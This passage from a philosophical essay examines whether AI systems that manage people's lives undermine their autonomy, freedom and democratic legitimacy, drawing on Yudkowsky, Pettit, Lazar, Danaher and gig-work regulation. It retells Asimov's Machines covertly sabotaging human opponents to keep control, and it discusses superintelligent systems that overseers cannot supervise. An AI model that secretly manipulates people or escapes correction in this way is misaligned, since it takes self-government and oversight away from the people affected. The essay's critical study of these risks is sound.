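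The result machine can be reversed in the same way. In the reversed case, a woman of fifty discovers that a system has secretly arranged her successes, steering customers to her shop and suitable men to her table at weddings. It offers to stop, after which she will do somewhat worse. She may well ask it to carry on. Attachment to the familiar would explain that choice, but not why the discovery would upset her or make her wonder which of her achievements were hers, so part of the intuition survives. Some of her distress could come from the secrecy, though, and a person who had always known about the system might feel none. That would not prove that this person had lost nothing, since people who grow up without music do not miss it either. The thought experiments give some reason to believe that doing things oneself matters, but little idea of how much.

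### Benevolent managers in fiction and theology

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) imagines a whole society in this woman's position. Computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, but small things have started to go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these faults deliberately to remove their opponents from positions of influence, because they calculate that humanity would suffer without them. They do each opponent as little harm as they can. The world's chief administrator protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, wars and economic forces that it did not understand.

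Calvin is right that people did not control the economy before. But a farmer can work around a drought by digging a well, because the drought does not respond to his plans. The Machines would be harder to work around because they would adjust to whatever their opponents tried next.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky builds a proposal on this difference in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He worries that people given very powerful help may stop trying because they expect a rescue, like some children with large trust funds. The help may also break the link between a person's choices and how her life turns out, even if she keeps trying.

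His example of a broken link is an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the remaining $250. She earned 99.975 percent of the money herself, but if the AI had foreseen that she would earn nothing, it would have given her the whole million. If she earns *e*, her final wealth is the larger of *e* and $1,000,000, so below a million her effort makes no difference to the total. If the AI instead gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her alone, her wealth is $1,000,000 + *e*, and each dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much money but interferes less with her life. Some welfare benefits have the same effect as the first AI because they top income up to a fixed level and withdraw a pound for every pound the claimant earns.

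Yudkowsky concedes that this preference seems, awkwardly, to depend on how the helper reached its decision as well as on what it did. A commenter on the post suggested a simpler account, in which the preference depends on what the helper would have done if she had worked more or less hard. This looks like an improvement, because it explains the complaint about the $250 without examining how the AI reasons.

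Yudkowsky's solution is for a powerful AI to improve the background rules of the world and then stop meddling. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to use in planning their own futures, as engineers use gravity. He compares this with courts that follow precedent. On one rationale, judges do so more to give people a predictable setting for contracts and plans than to reach the best result in each case.

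Under this proposal, the city would allocate school places by a published rule that gives priority to siblings and then to children who live nearby, so parents could see how moving house would affect their child's chances. A system that recalculated each year which school would suit each child might match children to schools better, but parents could do little with it, because anything they changed would go into the next calculation. The published rule would send some children to schools that suit them worse, which is a real drawback. Another commenter raised the problem that improved rules might have to be so complicated that they would in effect need an intelligence to run them. A formula with 3,000 variables could be useless to a parent even if it stayed fixed for decades. Yudkowsky himself thinks modern law has a similar problem, since no one person can know all the regulations.

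The theologian John Hick addressed the related question of why a good and all-powerful God would leave people to struggle. He answered that God wanted people to develop into moral beings through their own choices in a world with real dangers, and that virtue acquired this way is worth more than virtue God might have built in. On his account, God therefore keeps an "epistemic distance", meaning that his existence is not so obvious that people would feel him watching and lose their freedom to choose whether to respond to him.

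The parallel supports a helper who holds back, but it fails in two ways. First, the helper must actually stay out of people's lives. A system that hid its interventions so that people felt independent would be deceiving them, and Yudkowsky objects to that because people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do. Second, the dangers are much harder for a city to justify than for Hick, who could appeal to a life after death. A child who dies in a road accident develops no virtues in this life, and a council that could have prevented the accident cannot defend itself by saying that danger builds character. Hick's reasoning is strongest where people can recover from their mistakes, as the student could if she tried carpentry for a year and disliked it.

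### Choosing to hand decisions over

The most serious objection to all of this is that delegating decisions can be an exercise of autonomy. A woman who thinks it over and gives an adviser charge of her money is still governing her own life. Nobody has time to decide everything, and if she delegates her pension and her gas bill, she has more attention for her work and children. Someone who stopped her in the name of her autonomy would be putting his judgement in place of hers.

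People seem to delegate selectively. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Only 15 percent of all answers were for the entire task, and 16 percent for none of it.

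People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with 0.08 points less desired automation, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with 0.47 points more. This suggests that the philosophers' concern matters to ordinary users, but much less than whether they trust the AI. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and most respondents already liked AI.

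Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or has the final say. Participants' written answers are better evidence that people want to be involved than that they want the final say. Of those who described how they would want the AI to work, two thirds asked for help or collaboration and nearly half asked it to carry out the task. Fewer than 9 percent explicitly wanted to review, approve or override what it did, though others may have assumed they could.

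The argument from chosen delegation does not apply to the parents whose council hands the allocation of school places to an AI, because they delegated nothing. Even for the woman, who chose to delegate, things can go wrong later. She may lose skills, her preferences may change, and she may be unable to take the decisions back.

Losing a skill is often harmless. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that people who use satellite navigation are not disempowered by losing the ability to steer by the stars. On their account, the loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge what they value or act on those values. The woman can safely forget how to fill in a tax return, but if she forgets how to tell whether her adviser is serving her well, her decision to keep him no longer means much.

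Sharma and colleagues looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the paper came out. People are free to ignore a chatbot's advice, so this is evidence about voluntary reliance, not AI management. The researchers count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Since transcripts rarely reveal what someone really values, they mostly had a language model rate each conversation's potential for these effects.

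Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076 percent of the total. But about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, against less than 1 percent of those on software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, and a few returned to say that they regretted it. The researchers give "it wasn't me" as one expression of this regret. These people had lost what Scanlon's husband would lose if an app chose the anniversary present. In 0.018 percent of conversations, there were signs that someone had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. The researchers regard such figures as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

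Some of the most dependent users asked for guidance on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. Single conversations cannot show whether these users' abilities had declined, and people who were already struggling may rely on a chatbot most.

The evidence on changed preferences is more troubling. Any long relationship changes what people want, and a woman who comes to share her husband's love of opera has not lost her autonomy. But Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence is violated when the delegate has shaped the judgement a person uses to approve of it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs that they had acted against their own values, probably because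 many of them had noticed and regretted it. People can evidently be pleased with a conversation that has misled them, so the student's satisfaction with her arranged life is weak evidence that she still governs it. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less compliant reply.

Mill objected to selling oneself into slavery because the person could not later withdraw. He thought that people's choices deserve respect because people exercise their freedom in making them, and that this reason does not apply to a contract that ends their freedom. Most delegation is very different from slavery because people can dismiss their advisers. But a right to withdraw is of little use to someone who can no longer manage alone, or whose bank deals only with advisers. If enough people delegate, the alternatives may disappear for everyone.

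People may also start following a system without making much of a decision. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" without reading the terms, because the dialog box will not go away. If the student started following the careers system like that, it would be hard to call her arranged life the result of an autonomous choice. That description would be more plausible if she had tried choosing for herself first, looked at the system's record, and kept enough savings and knowledge of carpentry to leave.

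## Living under power that cannot be challenged

The student with some savings and carpentry skills can stop following the careers system, but most parents in the city have no such way out of the system that allocates school places. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, hold that this dependence can make the parents less free, however well the system treats their children.

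### Freedom as having no master

Republican philosophers hold that having a master makes a person unfree, even if the master rarely interferes. They reject the familiar view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* tests that view with a master who may legally whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and one who learns to read his master's moods and keep his favour becomes freer every year. Republicans find this absurd because, although the slave is better off, he can still do only what his master is willing to let him do. Kind treatment does not answer his complaint, because he objects to having a master. Frederick Douglass wrote of his own enslavement that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

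The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to turn this idea into a theory of freedom as non-domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) lists four ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a cost), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. For example, an employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes at election time, because she still needs his permission to speak.

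Many powers of this sort are too slight to matter. Pettit objects to them when they extend to the basic liberties, meaning the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, moving house and making contracts. He considers these liberties adequately protected when people pass the "eyeball test", which means they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on what the other could do to them.

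Power is not domination if the people under it control how it is used. In Pettit's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob can keep her from a drink tonight, but only on her instructions. Republicans disagree about what control requires when many people are involved. A procedural reading requires only that effective rules or goals, known to everyone concerned, constrain the power. A democratic reading requires the people concerned to control it themselves, directly or indirectly. An admissions rule that the council published and no official could depart from might satisfy the procedural reading, but the democratic reading would also require residents to share control of the rule.

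Some critics think non-domination is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. Suppose two couriers each have a one percent chance a year of unfairly losing their jobs. The first courier's risk is low because her manager is kind, and the second's is low because a tribunal would overturn an unfair dismissal. Republican theorists say that only the first is dominated. A critic can reply that the odds already capture the difference, since the first courier's risk would rise sharply if she quarrelled with her manager. That explains much of the intuition but not all of it, because even if the manager would stay kind through any quarrel, it would still be up to him whether she kept her job.

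Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, also rejects the republican view. He understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, partly because he thinks the possibility of such interference cannot be eliminated. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that if other people's mere ability to interfere makes someone unfree, then everyone is always unfree, because any group of strangers could band together against them. Pettit replies that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. By contrast, racist customers in a café already have power over a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him in taunting that person. Pettit's reply leaves AI management open to the republican complaint, because the council and its supplier already have their powers.

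### The argument that AI management dominates

Applied to AI management, the republican argument runs as follows.

1. People are unfree to the extent that an agent can interfere at will in choices that matter for their lives.
2. AI management gives an agent the means to interfere in such choices.
3. The people under AI management have no effective check on how the agent uses those means.
4. AI management therefore makes them unfree, even if its decisions are good.

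The third premise is a factual claim that will be true of some arrangements and false of others. Testing it also requires comparing the system with what it replaced. An admissions officer already had power over parents before the council bought its system, so AI management reduces parents' freedom only if they could check the officer's power better than they can check the system's.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing officials' discretion with automation realises the rule of law more completely. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports three reasons they give. Algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, officials no longer need discretion to apply the rules, and decisions no longer vary with an official's mood, hunger or pride. This benefits a claimant who used to flatter the clerk handling her file, but whoever can rewrite the software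 may now have the power that the clerks have lost. Sparks and Jayaram also see this danger, so in their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, they require citizens to have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm would simply carry out its creators' will. Hamilton, who thinks that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users, therefore regards his argument as compatible with theirs.

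### Whether something without a will can dominate

The second premise is the weakest, because it requires an agent and the system may not be one. Pettit defines an agent fairly broadly, as a system that reliably achieves some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He uses this definition to show that groups can be agents. His examples include a council that works out how to deal with each new danger to the public and a team of lifeguards with a ready plan for each of a few emergencies. The definition does not mention consciousness, and software that reroutes traffic around a crash seems to fit it.

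However, Pettit also holds that a dominator must be aware of its power. Someone who does not know that he could interfere has the means to do so but not, strictly, the power. Routing software that represents only vehicles and delays seems unable to be aware that it could ruin a particular driver's day. A system that predicted how people would respond to threats, and chose its actions accordingly, would come closer to this awareness. On Pettit's account, the city's traffic system probably dominates nobody, though the people who control it may.

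A learning system might, however, adjust to its opponents as Asimov's Machines do, closing each loophole as residents found it. The residents would then be in much the same practical position as people with a master, even if the system had no will. This is a reason to worry about adaptive systems, whether or not "domination" is the right word.

Kolodny would avoid the puzzle by redefining the complaint. He thinks people object to ranking below another person, and that only natural persons can rank above anyone. Software and companies could not be superiors on this view, so the courier's complaint would be about the managers behind the app. Pettit objects that Kolodny's account, as he reads it, implies that a husband with legal power over his wife does not subordinate her if he never uses or welcomes that power. The husband's good will would then be enough to solve the problem, which the example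 of the kindly master was supposed to rule out.

### Owners, systems and arrangements nobody controls

In most existing cases, the power belongs to an owner or operator. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) defines algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power when an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how that power operates. In the companies it discusses, owners and managers act together as a group agent, with the algorithm as their tool. The remedy is to restrain the owners and managers through employment law, courts and unions, or to transfer control to someone else.

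That remedy is not enough if the owner does not control the system either. In that case, Lazar thinks the system may itself exercise power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the extreme case of a superintelligent agent, whose abilities radically exceed those of its overseers. Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by narrowing an official's mandate. Central bank independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. But if the domination comes from the gap in ability, there may be no institution to reform, and a formal right to override the system achieves little if nobody is able to use it in practice. A council that may switch off its traffic system but cannot tell when it should has a mild version of this problem. The safest remedy is to withhold powers that people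 could not supervise or take back.

Sometimes nobody controls the power a person lives under. Suppose every employer in a region independently buys the same hiring software, and it gives one applicant a low score. No single employer has power over her whole career, and the supplier may never have heard of her. Some republican theorists would call her position structural domination, a term they already use for workers who must work for some employer to live, though not for any particular one. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, observes that radical republicans rely heavily on this idea but have not developed its theory enough.

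The software's popularity makes the applicant easier to dominate, since someone with few alternatives will accept a contract that puts her at an employer's mercy. Pettit would not say that the popularity itself dominates her, because it is not an agent. He also allows that people can have a valid complaint when nobody has wronged them, and that they can address it to the state because the state can put things right. Here the state might provide an income for people out of work or stop employers from all relying on one score, whereas suing a single employer would do little good.

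### Lazar's Algorithmic City

Lazar calls the network of social relations that run through software the "Algorithmic City". It includes social media, online marketplaces, messaging apps and the programs that monitor warehouse workers. He calls such systems algorithmic intermediaries because they stand between people and affect what they can do to or for one another. A delivery app is a clear example because it connects customers, restaurants and couriers. Lazar excludes software that only helps officials decide where to intervene, such as the system that flags benefit claims.

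He contrasts two ways of exercising power. Extrinsic power limits a relationship from outside. A law against assault, for example, leaves people able to commit assault and punishes them afterwards. Intermediary power makes up the relationship itself, and so determines what can happen within it. Meta made it impossible for users of its virtual world Horizons to grope one another's avatars by building in a boundary around each one. Human go-betweens have always had some of this power. Iago, who destroys a marriage in *Othello* by carrying lies, adapts to his victims but can work on only a few people at a time, whereas algorithmic intermediaries can adapt to each user across billions of relationships.

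Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives online and software has removed every forbidden option. Nobody can steal or send a banned message, so nobody needs laws or has to obey them. People could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose which options to remove. Lazar concludes that a theory of authority must cover the right to govern in general, as well as the right to make laws and punish those who break them.

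Lazar judges governing power by what it aims at, how those in charge use it, and who they are. The aims must be justified. The procedures must give the governed a part in making the rules, let them see how the rules work, apply the rules consistently, hold those in charge to account, and leave people able to resist. Those in charge must get their authority from the community they govern, through democratic procedures. He thinks Facebook's Oversight Board often reaches reasonable decisions by impeccable procedures, but lacks authority to govern because the company simply decided to create it.

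Resistance matters most to people under power they cannot otherwise challenge. Law depends on people knowing the rules and mostly choosing to comply, which Lazar calls an "accidental virtue". People can therefore also disobey in public and invite others to join them. In Pre-Emptopolis, the rules work just as well if the designers keep them secret. Still, Lazar does not want to abolish intermediary power, since people also need it to protect them from other users.

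*Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (Jørgensen, 2023), a comment on an earlier draft of Lazar's work, objects to his starting point. Lazar asks what gives rulers the right to govern, whereas Jørgensen would start by asking what options the governed must have to avoid oppression. Her approach also covers cases in which there is no ruler whose authority anyone could question. A group suffers an injustice, as the applicant with the low score does, when many people's uncoordinated actions leave it open to exploitation.

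Jørgensen also denies that removing options in advance is especially characteristic of software. Into the 1880s, American law kept married women from holding property in their own names by defining a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person, without needing to forbid or punish anything. People can be married, hold office or have credit only if an institution recognises it, so whoever controls the institution can make these things impossible. Speech is much harder to control in this way, online or off. When Chinese censors blocked criticism in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper and internet users posted walls of text repeating the word for "good".

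Her examples show that Lazar draws the contrast between code and law too sharply. His three tests still hold, since they apply to a marriage law as well as to an app. The distinction also helps explain why couriers are so exposed. An account on a delivery platform exists only while the company recognises it, so a courier who loses hers cannot keep working there without permission, whereas a banned writer might keep writing.

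### Work under a delivery app

Muldoon and Raekstad describe how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo can automatically assign a worker's tasks, route, rate of pay and time to complete each job. Suppose a courier logs on. The software decides which orders to offer her, and the company chooses how much to tell her about each one. Her pay may change with demand. The software records how fast she rides and whether she turns orders down, and customers rate her. Depending on her record, the company may give her a bonus or deactivate her account, which ends her work there. Managers have traditionally controlled information, tasks, rewards and punishments, but a handful of them can now do so for thousands of workers.

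The penalties count as interference even if they are small. If the courier loses her bonus for refusing an order across an icy bridge, she can still refuse, but no longer without a penalty. Some gig workers told Human Rights Watch (2026) that ratings, bonuses and similar pressures had led them to accept unsafe orders. Workers also said they spent 30 to 50 percent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay.

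The companies answer that couriers are free because they choose their own hours. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that workers enjoy this, which is a considerable freedom if freedom means non-interference. *Freedom, domination and the gig economy* argues that such language obscures how vulnerable the workers are. A courier may choose to work on Friday evening, but the company sets the pay. How much this matters depends on her alternatives. A student who delivers meals for pocket money can ignore a bad rating more easily than a parent with rent to pay and no other job offers.

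Many couriers are also poorly paid. A survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A company could answer the objection about low pay by paying more, but Muldoon and Raekstad stress that better wages do not by themselves remove domination. A platform that paid well but could deactivate anyone at will would still be in the position of the kindly master.

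### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to Human Rights Watch, the directive presumes that platform workers are employees when the company directs and controls their work. Companies must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems or changing them substantially. Companies may not fire workers by algorithm, monitor their private conversations, track them off duty or predict who will join a union. The Hungarian news site 444 reports that companies also may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

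Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, 444 reported, citing EUobserver. About ten other governments had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch said that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft law by late November. The European Commission can now take late states to the CJEU, which can fine them. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

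Where the rules do become law, they will limit some of a platform's powers much more than others. The right to an explanation alone leaves a courier rather like the slave who has learned to read his master's moods. She can avoid penalties more easily, but the company can still impose them. The explanation checks the company's power when she can use it to challenge a decision before someone the company does not control.

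The ban on firing by algorithm has a similar limit. It requires a manager to make the decision, but a manager who can sack people at will dominates them as much as one who leaves the decision to software. Human reviewers also may not really examine such decisions. The presumption of employment may do more for the courier's freedom, because employees have safeguards against arbitrary dismissal. If she can challenge an unfair dismissal before a court or tribunal that can overturn or penalise it, the company can no longer end her work merely because it wants to. The ban on predicting union membership also helps, by making it harder for a company to identify likely organisers before they have organised anyone.

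On the procedural reading of non-domination, well-enforced rules of this kind could end much of the company's domination over dismissal, but would only soften its power over pay and the allocation of orders. Above the minimum wage, the company can still change its formula, because it must consult the workers' representatives but does not need their agreement. On the democratic reading, couriers would need a real share of control over the formula. Muldoon and Raekstad suggest that platform cooperatives might use algorithms without domination. Couriers who owned such a company could vote on how its software set their pay, though an outvoted courier would still have to accept the rate.

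## Democratic legitimacy and rule by algorithm

The outvoted courier has to accept a pay rate she opposed, and she may ask what gives the vote the right to bind her. Residents can ask the same about the city's budget, whether councillors or an AI system set it. Legitimacy is what gives a public decision procedure the right to bind the people under it, and a good decision can lack it. Nobody would have to pay a council tax that an accountant, acting on his own, had worked out and billed, even if the tax were perfect.

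Critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), they have mostly done so without engaging with political philosophers' work on it.

### Results and procedures

Danaher sorts philosophers' accounts of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists think a procedure is legitimate only because of its consequences. On their view, a traffic system that prevents more casualties than the council did is more legitimate for that reason alone. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the best outcome in advance, so they judge the procedure itself, for example by whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Mixed accounts judge a procedure by both its consequences and its own virtues.

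Danaher prefers a mixed account, partly because procedures and outcomes are hard to separate. If investigators humiliate a benefit claimant at an interview, one philosopher may call this a bad procedure and another may count her distress as a bad outcome. A mixed account does not have to decide between them, because it counts the humiliation either way. But it does have to weigh understanding and participation against things like casualties and money, and Danaher does not say how to compare them.

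### Estlund on rule by those who know best

The philosopher David Estlund worried that a concern for results might justify "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Danaher sets out the argument in four steps.

1. There are outcomes, independent of the procedure, by which people should judge whether a public decision procedure is legitimate.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of these outcomes than others.
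3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Decision procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

The first premise is hard to reject, because a critic could then fault a budget only for how the council adopted it, even if it bankrupted the city. Rejecting the second means claiming that nobody knows more about public finance than anybody else. Estlund objects to the step from knowledge to authority, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to make him eat it.

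Estlund requires a procedure to be justifiable to the people under it, in terms they can understand. A panel of economists might set an excellent budget but be unable to explain it to residents, or even to put some of their own expertise into words. Residents could also reasonably reject the panel because they suspected its motives. Estlund's requirement is stricter than Raz's normal justification thesis, which could give the economists authority over a resident simply because she would do better by following them.

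### Danaher's argument about algorithms

Danaher extends Estlund's worry to software with a parallel argument. Drawing on the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, he notes that people may know better about only one kind of decision, or only for a short time, without belonging to a permanent elite. A council that prefers software to its officials because the software predicts better favours a decision-maker on similar grounds.

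5. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
7. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision procedures.

A system is opaque when residents cannot understand how it reaches its decisions. This can be true even if it uses only information they knowingly handed over, so opacity is a separate complaint from secret data collection by organisations.

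Danaher gives the small-scale example of an Amazon warehouse where workers cannot find goods without an algorithm's directions. People used to store similar goods together, so a new worker could guess that a novel would be near the other books. The algorithm's arrangement apparently wastes less stock and moves it faster, but no human could keep track of it. Danaher fears that governments could likewise start with simple systems for making public decisions and end up with ones that nobody can follow. He cites the writer Evgeny Morozov, who says that people attracted by slimmer waistlines and cleaner air may end up behind "invisible barbed wire".

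The warehouse example shows how people come to depend on a system they cannot follow, but not why this would make the system illegitimate. A council owes a reason to a claimant it investigates, whereas Amazon does not owe its workers a reason for putting a kettle on a particular shelf.

It is harder to say how much people need to understand. A tax authority could announce that its system picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. Danaher thinks this would be too little, because respecting citizens as equals requires that they can scrutinise the factors behind the choice, though not every detail of the code.

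Engineers could try to build systems that meet this standard, but Danaher sees several obstacles. Companies protect trade secrets, and agencies fear that people will game a system they understand. Machine learning produces rules that even its programmers may be unable to explain, and more interpretable methods seem to involve trade-offs. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so an output may depend on how many programs interact. To the objection that the programmers are the real rulers, Danaher answers that they may not understand the system either, and that if they do, rule by programmers is just another epistocracy.

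### Resisting or accommodating the systems

Morozov urges people to politicise the problem and sabotage the systems. Danaher doubts that this would work across all of government, because devices that gather data are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them. He also thinks sabotage might be wrong, because algorithms can help electricity grids use renewable energy and help tax agencies find evasion, and they may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. These are good reasons not to dismantle every system, but they don't require a council to accept any particular one, so it could keep the traffic system and refuse the one that sets the budget.

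Danaher then looks for ways to keep the systems while preserving people's part in decisions, the most familiar of which is human review. Crawford and Schultz, for example, want people to receive notice that an algorithm has targeted them, a chance to examine the evidence and the logic, and an appeal to an impartial adjudicator. Review achieves little if the reviewers cannot interpret the system. Even if the law allowed only interpretable systems, most claimants and judges would still need experts to explain them, and would rarely feel confident enough to challenge those experts. Danaher concludes that review would tend to replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

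Another proposal, which he defended in an earlier paper, is to improve people's reasoning with drugs or brain implants. He now thinks that raising everyone to the level of the most capable humans might protect them from a human elite, but would not help them follow a system that sorts billions of pieces of data.

Supporters of "sousveillance", or watching from below, want citizens to record the authorities. A claimant who recorded her interview could prove what she had said, but she would still not know how the system had turned her answers into a score.

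She might do better with her own AI assistant to interpret the system. Danaher replies that individuals lack the large datasets that companies and governments hold, and would depend on whoever built the assistant. Users might also just do what the assistant recommended. When he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but top players could make poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner probably adds little, which strengthens his point.

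Some philosophers think that tools can become part of a person's mind, so an AI assistant's understanding of the system might count as the user's own. Danaher finds this theory too controversial to rely on, and adds that someone who uses a calculator does not consciously understand the steps. The most extreme proposal is to integrate the technology into people's brains. Danaher considers this highly speculative, and wonders whether people who had all merged with the same network would still be separate individuals whose participation mattered.

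Danaher's best hope is to combine legal review with enhancement. The law would permit only systems that the ablest people could understand, and enhancement would help everyone else understand them too. He is pessimistic that the enhancement technology will arrive in time. A more modest combination may be feasible, since an advice charity could already run an AI assistant that explained decisions to benefit claimants. The assistant would need the benefits office to disclose the factors it used, so this approach would still rely mostly on legal review.

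### Whether people need to understand the system

Most residents could not explain how their council currently sets its budget. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every procedure, hardly any modern government would be legitimate. Danaher concedes that people already rely on experts, but he regards this as a compromise that they should overcome if they can. He also thinks that unequal access to data may make it worse.

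This concession weakens his argument, because he has to show that algorithms are harder to understand than the offices they replace. Sometimes they are. A tribunal can ask an official why she opened a claim, although she may invent a tidy reason afterwards. If a learned system flagged the claim, nobody may be able to explain why. The fifth premise would be more defensible if it required that people, or representatives they trust, be able to find out why a decision was made and contest it. A published rule for allocating school places would meet this requirement even if most parents never read it.

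*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* accepts that opaque government can lose legitimacy, but only because it goes on to violate the public's rights and its duties to them. This fits the examples well. If a claimant has a right to challenge an investigation, an unexplained score violates it, while an incomprehensible formula for timing traffic lights may violate nobody's rights. The paper adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. It concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that critics need new grounds for their objection. That may be true of a system that governs alone, but it helps the city much less, because the council keeps its duties, including any duty to explain itself, whatever software it buys.

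Voters could also authorise a system themselves. Suppose residents vote to let the traffic system run for four years, receive a yearly record of its results, and then vote on whether to keep it. They would have helped choose the procedure, though not each decision, much as citizens accept courts without voting on verdicts. It would be hard to call such a system illegitimate merely because few residents could understand its code.

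But the vote has to be a real choice. Residents need to know what they are authorising, which is easier for a traffic system with stated goals than for one that sets the whole budget. The city must also be able to return to the old arrangement, and the debate before the vote must be reasonably free of manipulation. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* treats the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica as raising this last problem, because the scandal concerned the conditions under which democratic processes justify a government's power.

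AI may make those conditions harder to meet. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Hofweber's argument that voting and public debate become harder to defend when AI can predict what people want and shape what they hear. A supplier that ran both the city's traffic and its residents' news feeds could influence the vote on renewing its contract.

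### Equality and a ruler nobody controls

On one influential view, a fair vote binds the people who lose it because voting settles a disagreement without placing anyone above anyone else. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. When residents disagree about the budget, equal votes let each of them see that her judgement counted for as much as her neighbour's.

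Kolodny's complaint about ranking below other people leads to a similar argument. If some people decide for everyone and the rest lack an equal chance to influence them, the rest are their inferiors, however good the decisions are. This explains better than Danaher's argument why expertise is not enough, because residents might fully understand the economists' budget and still object that the economists had ranked themselves above everyone else.

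The argument from rank may not apply to an AI ruler, since Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be superiors. For example, a system might allocate school places after its designers have died, with nobody able to alter, exploit or switch it off. Parents would be under its power roughly as they are under the power of the weather, but no person would be their superior.

Real systems are seldom like this, because somebody chooses the goals and the data and can usually change the software. Residents without an equal say over those people would rank below them. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) nevertheless argue that certain advanced AI systems are becoming centres of power in their own right. They want policymakers to treat such systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do, without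 attributing personhood to them. Even if this argument is right, Kolodny could deny that such a system outranks anyone.

Equal powerlessness may not be enough for democratic legitimacy. Suppose that only landowners may vote on the roads in two towns. One town then gives everyone a vote, while the other abolishes voting and lets a system that no one can alter decide. Both changes make residents equal by ending the landowners' privilege. If equal rank were all that mattered, and the roads were equally good, neither change would be better than the other. But only the first town's residents can govern themselves collectively, for example by deciding together to close a street to cars.

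Together, the second town's residents have lost all control of their roads, although a defender could rightly say that each has lost very little, because one vote among 200,000 almost never changes the result. Christiano's version of the argument raises another difficulty, because if the system cuts library hours in one district, people there may be unable to tell whether it gave them equal weight and found less need, or gave them less weight. Auditors could help by swapping the districts' names and running the system again, but with equal votes, residents could see without an auditor that they had counted equally.

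### The oven of Akhnai

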